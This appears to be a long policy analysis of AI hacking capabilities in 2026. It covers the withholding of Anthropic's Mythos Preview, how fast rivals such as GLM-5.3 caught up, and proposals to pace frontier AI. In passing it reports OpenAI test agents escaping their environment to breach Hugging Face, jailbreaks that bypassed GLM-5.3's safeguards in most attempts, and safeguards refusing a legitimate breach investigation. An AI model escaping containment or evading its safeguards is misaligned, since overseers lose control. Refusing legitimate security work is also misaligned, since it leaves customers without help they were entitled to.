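Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also came out in April, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

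Those seven months measure how far ahead of the trend the capability appeared, not the delay before a rival matched it. A rival that is also ahead of the trend can match it sooner. The two confidence intervals overlap, so GPT-5.5 may have been closer to Mythos Preview than the central estimates suggest.

Some sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI traces part of this disagreement to a mix-up between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's partners received a much stronger one. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to show differences between the best models.

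The stronger version did better on harder tests, completing an attack on one of AISI's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier frontier models, though these were already improving quickly.

Mythos Preview's clearest advantage over earlier models was in exploiting flaws. It could often turn a known flaw into an attack that ran code of the attacker's choosing, which earlier models could rarely do.

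The evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead in finding flaws is weaker. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one more flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. The security company Aisle claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw that somebody has already located may be easier than finding it in a large program.

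Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted an experienced security researcher with early access to the model, who said AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months if not years. On 11 May, Google announced that a major cybercrime group had used AI to find an unknown flaw and was planning to exploit it on a large scale. Only Glasswing's members had Mythos Preview at the time, so the group had probably used a different model.

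Buyers who only wanted to find software flaws lost little when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, because substitutes were already available. Leakage was therefore high from the first day. Mythos Preview would still have saved experts some time, since it raised fewer false alarms than the substitutes and was better at judging which flaws were serious. But buyers who wanted working attacks had far fewer alternatives.

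### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic. Public records also show a surge. In April, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at about 2.4 times their 2025 monthly rate, and in May at about 3.6 times, according to Epoch AI. Both figures were likely to grow, because newly found flaws take time to enter the records.

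Some of that increase may have had other causes. Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of searching, and OpenAI had its own programme, Daybreak. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. But the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. Which model found a flaw matters little to defenders, as long as someone fixes it before an attacker finds it.

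There is less evidence about fixes. Anthropic's announcement described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic fingerprint of the details, so that it could later prove what it had known without helping attackers now. It promised to report within 90 days on the fixed flaws that it could disclose.

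The figure of 10,000 counts flaws found, but users are protected only once the software's maintainers write a patch and users install it. If AI was already finding more flaws than people could deal with, the shortage was of people to check and release the fixes. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, far less than the $100 million it offered for running the model. The model could also help write patches, but busy volunteers still had to review them.

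### Who caught up, and when

GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, so a customer who found it an adequate substitute waited at most 23 days. On 9 June, 63 days after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. At about the same time, it released Mythos 5, which was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, by mid-August at the latest.

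With these models, a company that wanted AI that was better at programming no longer had to wait. The models were less useful to a criminal, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for organisations that register. In a test by Fasano and colleagues, simple tricks for getting past safeguards failed against the protected Claude models. A criminal would therefore have been more interested in a capable open-weight model.

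Some commentators thought that such a model had arrived by June. On 26 June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap. For building attacks, they did not do so until about two months later. The best freely available model when Uren wrote was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released ten days earlier. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview had far surpassed.

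On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to its model page, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from post-training, during which hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 at building exploits, after only two months.

Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). But its skill at exploiting flaws grew beyond what the company had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI. A developer could therefore end up with a dangerous capability before deciding whether to withhold it.

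### Z.ai's own two-week delay

Z.ai also said it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, until about 28 August, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. It planned to test and strengthen the safeguards during the delay, while selected security partners could use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also lists the model as available through Z.ai's subscriptions and paid API. If it was on sale there from the start, the delay affected only buyers who needed the weights.

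Those buyers waited the full two weeks because no other open-weight model was as good. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, against 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Barry reported that GLM-5.3 was still the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in mid-October. By that measure, buyers would have waited at least nine weeks from the announcement for an equivalent if Z.ai had never published the weights. Z.ai thus had more power over the supply of open weights than Anthropic did, but it chose to withhold them for only two weeks.

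Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. But Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past these safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that result, but AISI got past an earlier Chinese model's refusals about as easily.

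Z.ai presented its release as help for defenders whom Anthropic had left out, such as small security teams and open-source developers. It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and claimed its models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious.

One incident supports its argument. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suffered a breach when OpenAI's test agents escaped their environment. Axios reported that safeguards stopped the leading US models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. The leading developers had turned away a legitimate customer, which found another supplier at once.

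### Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos

In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 on a benchmark called CyberGym, by 84.5% to 83.8%. This result and the lag of six to seven months that Barry found can both be right, because they measure different abilities.

CyberGym contains 1,507 flaws from past software. According to Epoch AI, the model receives a description of each flaw and has to write code that makes the program crash, although news reports often call CyberGym a test of finding flaws. Z.ai's lead of 0.7 percentage points amounts to about 11 flaws, which could easily be chance. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and Epoch AI suspects that the best models have more or less reached the highest possible score. A near-tie on CyberGym is therefore weak evidence of which model is the better hacker.

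Harder tests separate the models better, but the gap depends on which version of Mythos is compared. In Z.ai's tests on ExploitBench, which awards points for each stage of an attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, far behind Mythos 5. That score was close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April. Z.ai's and CAISI's results seem roughly comparable, because the two got similar scores for GLM-5.2.

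In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). The six-attempt difference is too small to show that either model was better. On this narrow task, GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview but not with its successor. eWeek also reported a test on which GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

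GLM-5.3 had more trouble with multi-stage attacks. It completed three of 13 such scenarios from the security company Irregular at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model. Mythos Preview had completed 29.2% of its runs on a similar Irregular benchmark. Even if the scenarios were the same, GLM-5.3's success rate per run would be lower than 23% (three out of 13), because a scenario counts as completed after one success in several attempts.

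Epoch AI's index combines all these kinds of test, which helps explain why it ranks GLM-5.3 lower than ExploitBench alone would. GLM-5.3 scored about five points below Mythos Preview on the index. Its lag would be about four and a half to five and a half months if measured using the end of August, when the weights were due, instead of mid-October.

### How long the delay lasted

The table counts from 7 April and assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have put Mythos Preview on general sale that day.

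| What the buyer wanted | First adequate substitute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Help with finding flaws | Models already available | Little or none |
| A closed model of roughly similar ability | GPT-5.5 in April | Up to 23 days |
| A closed model at least as capable, for ordinary work | Fable 5 on 9 June | 63 days |
| Open weights that match Mythos on CyberGym | GLM-5.3, about 28 August | At most 143 days |
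| Open weights that build single attacks about as well | GLM-5.3, about 28 August | About 143 days |
| Open weights that match Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index | None by mid-October | More than 190 days |

The CyberGym figure is a maximum because another open model may have reached Mythos Preview's score earlier. We can extend the last row with a rough projection. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about one point a month between Mythos Preview and mid-October, or two points a month if we start from GPT-5.4 in March. If open-weight models improve at those rates, they would need another two and a half to five months after GLM-5.3 to gain the missing five points, making the total delay about seven to ten months.

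On either reading, an open-weight substitute took much longer to arrive than a closed one. But Anthropic would not have published Mythos Preview's weights even if it had sold access to the model to everyone. A criminal would have had to use it through Anthropic's service, get past its safeguards and avoid being banned. Withholding the model delayed only criminals who could have managed that. The rest would have waited about as long for open weights anyway, unless Z.ai could have finished sooner by training on the outputs of a publicly available Mythos Preview.

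This group of criminals is larger than it would be for a model on sale today, because Anthropic's safeguards were still immature. If the company could not yet block dangerous outputs reliably, a general release in April might have helped many attackers. By June it was confident enough in its safeguards to sell Fable 5.

For GLM-5.3, the substitute that eventually arrived, Z.ai charged $4.40 per million output tokens, about a twenty-eighth of the price of Mythos Preview. An attacker who could afford only a few attempts with Mythos Preview could afford many with GLM-5.3. If failed attempts don't harm the attacker, the extra attempts partly make up for a lower success rate.

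### What followed the open release

On 29 September Fasano and colleagues wrote that the comparable models Anthropic had expected "have now arrived". Defenders had nearly five months between the Glasswing announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. How much that time helped depends on what would have happened if attackers had had such a model in April.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, there was little public evidence of unusual harm. Lambert expected such a release to lead to more attacks, but by speeding up what was already happening rather than causing a sudden jump in risk.

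A wave of disclosures of serious flaws then followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert pointed to an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on the Firefox browser. An attacker would still have had to lure people to a malicious website, so the model had supplied only part of what a crime would require.

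The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence that Anthropic's restraint in April was unnecessary, though. By the end of August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws for nearly five months and had fixed at least some of what they found. If those fixes prevented attacks, the quiet was partly a result of Anthropic's restraint.

Black October does not show that open weights caused a disaster either, because a disclosure means that somebody has reported a flaw, and defenders report flaws when they find them. Lambert took Black October to mean that more people and money had gone into repairing the internet's software, which put heavy strain on the teams that respond to attacks. To measure what Glasswing achieved, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit were patched between April and August, and how many computers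 received the patches.

Anthropic kept restricting access after a rival published comparable weights. On 6 October it replaced Glasswing with three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals. Every tier includes its newer models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks on security work. This gives defenders more access, which makes sense when attackers can already download a substitute. Keeping the blocks for everyone else still has some effect because Anthropic's newest models are better than GLM-5.3.

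### When a government order stopped Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, a US government order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were unavailable until 1 July. Anthropic did not choose the suspension, so it is not evidence of how willing developers are to withhold a model. But customers lose access whether a suspension is voluntary or ordered, so this one gives some idea of where they turn instead.

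One analysis concluded, perhaps wrongly, that Z.ai had taken Anthropic's users on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can send requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 20.7% to 17.6%, while Z.ai's rose from nothing to 6.7%.

The traffic figures do not support that conclusion. Anthropic lost about 0.3 trillion tokens a week, while Z.ai's GLM models gained about 2.1 trillion. Even if all of Anthropic's lost traffic had gone to Z.ai, it would account for only a seventh of Z.ai's growth.

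Roughly three-quarters of the fall in Anthropic's share came from other companies' growth, and its own traffic shrank by only about 5%. If 2.1 trillion tokens were 6.7% of weekly traffic after the change, the total was about 31 trillion, and Anthropic's 17.6% was about 5.5 trillion. Before the change, Anthropic had about 5.8 trillion out of 28 trillion. Had it kept all that traffic while everyone else grew as they did, its share would still have dropped to about 18.4%.

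A simpler explanation for Z.ai's growth is that it released GLM-5.2 in the same week, on 16 June, and developers like to try new, inexpensive models. Z.ai cannot have built the model in response to an order issued four days earlier. Some customers may have tried it because Fable 5 was gone, but the figures don't distinguish them from those who would have tried it anyway.

Anthropic's traffic dropped only slightly, but more people may have switched to competitors than that suggests. Some Fable 5 users could have left for Z.ai or OpenAI while new customers took up Anthropic's older models, offsetting the loss in total traffic. But those older models stayed available, and moving to one of them was probably the easiest choice for customers whose software already worked with Claude. Customers who did so had a weaker model, but Anthropic kept their business.

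OpenRouter is also a poor guide to the whole market. It carries a small part of all AI traffic, and its users have chosen a service designed to make switching easy. A bank that buys Claude through a cloud contract would need longer to approve a new supplier, particularly a Chinese one. Some of the dates in the analysis are wrong, which matters because the argument depends on what happened in a single week.

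Calculating the leakage would require knowing how much work Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have done during the suspension and where that work went. Three days of sales are too few to estimate the amount of work. Hardly any customer had come to depend on Fable 5 in that time, so a similar order today, against a model that companies had used for months, could drive away many more customers.

Customers who needed a model at least as good as Fable 5 had to wait 19 days unless a rival offered one. Vetted security teams may have had an alternative in OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June, during the suspension, that OpenAI had just made the model more capable and less restricted. It outperformed Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, so a security team with access to it could have continued working with little interruption.

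The suspension also kept Fable 5 from developers who might have wanted to train on its outputs. Moonshot's Randy Xian counted only 15 days between Fable's release and Kimi K3's, apparently starting from Fable's return on 1 July. Fable had also been available for three days in June, so Moonshot had about 18 days to collect its outputs. K3 was still only about three months behind the frontier on Raschka's general measure, so losing access to one leading model for a few weeks did not leave Moonshot far behind.

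## Who would have to take part for restraint to hold

Restraint delays a capability only until someone who isn't taking part supplies it. If the participating developers wait *w* months and the nearest outsider is *g* months behind them, buyers wait *w* or *g* months, whichever is shorter. Adding participants helps only if the nearest remaining outsider is further behind.

The table estimates the longest delay that four groups could achieve. The clock starts when a leading US developer finishes a model with a new capability and would otherwise sell access to it. The remaining dates are assumptions based on the lags above:

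- A closed US rival has the capability after two months.
- The makers of the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, publish an equivalent after six months if they can learn from a US model on sale, and after nine if they can't.
- A smaller developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs 14 months if its compute grows fivefold a year and 24 if it doesn't grow. Both figures assume that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year.

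| Who holds back | Delay for a buyer of access | Delay for a buyer who needs the weights | What ends it | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One US developer | 2 months | 0–2 months | A closed rival's release | A sale is public, but only insiders see internal use |
| All leading US developers | 9 months | 3 months | A Chinese release | Evaluators inside the companies, audits of compute |
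| These and the makers of the best open-weight models | 14 months | 8 months | A smaller developer's release | Anyone can see published weights, but nobody can recall them |
| All of these, while governments freeze smaller developers' compute | 24 months | 18 months | Better algorithms, smuggled or rented chips | Chip counts, customs cases, cloud companies' records |

The last two rows are the least certain. If the compute needed falls only 2.7-fold a year, smaller developers take 21 months if their compute grows and about 56 months if it doesn't.

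Who would have to take part also depends on the buyer. When the other US developers join the first, a company that wants a better programming assistant waits seven months longer, but a criminal who needs private weights waits only one to three months longer.

### What one developer has done alone

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for a law and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. He still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

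Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company also won't use it for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security teams can use it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and that it calls all these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

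Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. How much later the world gets new capabilities depends on Anthropic's lead. If the company was two months ahead, they arrive six weeks later, but if it was only two weeks ahead, a rival reaches them after two weeks and leads for the other four.

Outsiders can't easily verify that a company has delayed training. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pre-training and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a sham pause. The first reader's worry is reasonable because Anthropic's compute contracts require it to pay for its chips whether or not it trains a model on them.

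*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that each frontier company give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own staff have. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises and would report incidents, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. This is better than trusting employees to speak up. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

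### The leading US developers together

Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successor. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human oversight. The rule would slow the next generation of models, but a company could still sell the new model during the wait.

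A wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the gap between US rivals, or longer, so a developer that waited alone could lose its lead. That may be why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and a longer period for everybody. If all the leading US developers waited, their nearest competitors outside the group would be Chinese. Amodei says the US lead over them is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and the measured lag in hacking is four to seven months. On those figures, one wait would end before Chinese developers caught up. But by Raschka's general measure the lead is 93 days, and a 90-day wait would use up almost all of it.

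If each new generation delayed US developers by the full 60 to 90 days and didn't delay their followers at all, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three generations. The lead would actually shrink more slowly, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait, and followers that train on US models' outputs would slow down too.

The heads of the leading AI developers have shown some willingness to act together. Within a day of Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed it, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Together with Amodei's own company, Anthropic, they account for all of the five US developers with the most compute except Meta. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that month, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

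Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Amodei's. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would agree on a limit and raise it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate for the next step.

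The two plans differ mainly in who would enforce them. Amodei wants a government agency that can block a training run as well as a release if a model's capabilities have outgrown its safety and security. Parekh points out that OpenAI's plan names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. That is a serious gap, because joint restraint raises the reward for breaking it. If four developers withhold a capability, the fifth can sell it without competition.

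### Checking a shared limit

Developers need a common measure to keep to a common limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The model's loss on each word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that word before seeing it. The average over a long text is the pre-training loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

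Pachocki published OpenAI's figures while accepting that they would help competitors see where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

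One problem with a limit on loss is that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards good outputs. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, a limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

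Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Limiting only pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

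Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap might therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain.

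That estimate gives a rough idea of how long a cap kept only by US developers could last. If they advanced at 52% of their old speed and followers kept their full pace, a six-month lead would shrink by 0.48 months every month and disappear after about a year. Across Ivanov's confidence interval, the lead would last between 9 and 24 months.

Another approach is to limit the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log all its computing work and publish audited totals. In their example, the share for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% serves customers. They admit that the basic scheme is too easy to cheat but argue that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a developer that declared 20% could be using 26%,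 nearly a third more.

A company could also relabel its capabilities research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities research, because missing some does more damage than counting too much. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would leave no compute for safety research, so they accept a more complicated definition.

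### The makers of open-weight models

Chinese open-weight developers would have to take part, because embedded evaluators in California can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights. A breach by an open-weight developer would be the easiest kind to detect but the hardest to repair. Some US companies would also have to join, because if only the Chinese developers held back, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo would become the next substitute.

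Some followers have also shown restraint. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Moonshot went further and removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The score rose by 48 points with the filtering and would have risen by 57.5 without it, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, probably because much of the skill comes from general programming and reasoning ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

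The loss may be greater for long attacks. The filtering doubled the failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack has ten steps, each step succeeds as often as a task on the test, and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing it falls from about 37% to 12%. An attacker who can retry a failed step loses much less, and anyone with the weights can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

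When one developer filters its training data, it weakens only one of the models a criminal could use, so the value of filtering depends on what else is available. GLM-5.3 was already free to download when Moonshot published its own weights, and a criminal can choose whichever model works better. If every maker of strong open-weight models filtered its training data, the criminal would have to use a weaker model or wait for a stronger one. Developers also give up less by filtering than by withholding a whole model, because ordinary customers hardly notice the difference, so competitors may be easier to persuade.

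The Chinese government could make such restraint compulsory. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

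The controls exempt public technology, so they can delay only future models, and only if officials refuse or stall the licences. China's commerce ministry has said that most AI technology will stay freely exportable. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the draft appeared. A foreign buyer who doesn't need weights could keep using Chinese models online even under strict licensing.

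### Chips and export controls

Chip export controls are the closest AI equivalent of the refusals that cut off execution drugs. They restrict a physical product with few makers, and like Britain's export ban, they apply even to companies that want to sell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has criticized pacing and has disagreed with Amodei over China all year. Few people would expect Nvidia to refuse Chinese customers voluntarily.

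The US has required licences for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the limits have changed with politics. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July 2026 the US position was hardening again and Anthropic was calling for tighter controls, saying Chinese rivals were catching up through distillation.

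If a government could completely stop the growth of compute for a developer with a tenth of the leader's, that developer would wait 12 months to reach a fixed capability instead of 7, based on Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress. Real controls add less delay because buyers find other ways to get compute.

The Center for a New American Security, a US research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would be enough for a serious developer but not for a national industry. They would equal about 6% of the compute China had at the end of 2025, roughly estimated at 2.4 million H100-equivalents.

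Renting chips abroad may matter more than smuggling them, because a company can use a rented chip without importing it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in South-East Asia to get access to Nvidia chips. Renting is easier to stop than smuggling, since the data centre's owner knows who is paying and can end the contract, but stopping it requires a rule that covers the customer as well as the shipment.

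Making its own chips is China's slowest way around the export controls, and could be the most lasting. Huawei and SMIC already make AI chips, but the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced lithography machines to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, but it had not yet produced working chips. If they succeed, ASML will no longer be the only supplier of these machines, which are the strongest chokepoint in the supply chain.

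Unlike execution drugs, chips last for years, so a ban on new chips mainly stops companies from adding compute. A frontier developer needs several times more compute every year, so the ban constrains it much sooner than a company that only wants to keep running an old model.

### Objections to joint restraint

An agreement among competitors to withhold a product looks like a cartel, which US competition law normally forbids even if the motive is good. Amodei accepts that some useful coordination is legally difficult without government support. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something companies could adopt individually, which is safer than a contract. But a company that holds back only because the others promise to do the same may still appear to have an agreement with them. A law that set the limit would remove most of that problem.

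It would also invite the charge that the leaders had written their own rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, by contrast, favours regulation but objects that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace it wants to set.

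The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, because a rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's position, and tighter chip controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to be ruinous. But the proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups the cost. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and courts to keep holding AI companies liable. There would be more reason for suspicion if the plan left enforcement to the industry, which is closer to what OpenAI has proposed.

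Withholding models also hurts defenders. Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws with Mythos Preview, and if developers had jointly withheld such models from everyone, those flaws would have remained for attackers to find later. Releasing models to chosen users avoids much of that loss, and Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts security work. But small security teams and volunteers are the most likely to be excluded.

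Joint restraint could also leave only a few companies with the strongest models, which they could use privately. Altman and Brockman themselves count preventing a concentration of power among the benefits of competition. Westover and Sheffield would leave sales to outsiders unrestricted, because access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. A limit on research compute fits that aim better than a ban on releases, but it doesn't keep a dangerous capability from buyers once a model has it.

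Finally, restraint may drive users to models with weaker safeguards. Suppose a closed model would have done one unit of harm a month, but developers jointly withhold it, and after nine months the same users move to an open-weight model that does two. Withholding the closed model has prevented nine units of harm by then, but the open-weight model does one extra unit each month, which cancels that benefit after another nine months. Developers can avoid most of the extra harm by releasing the guarded model once an unguarded equivalent exists, if users would still choose it. A joint promise to withhold therefore needs a rule for when it ends, and the obvious time is when an adequate open-weight substitute arrives.
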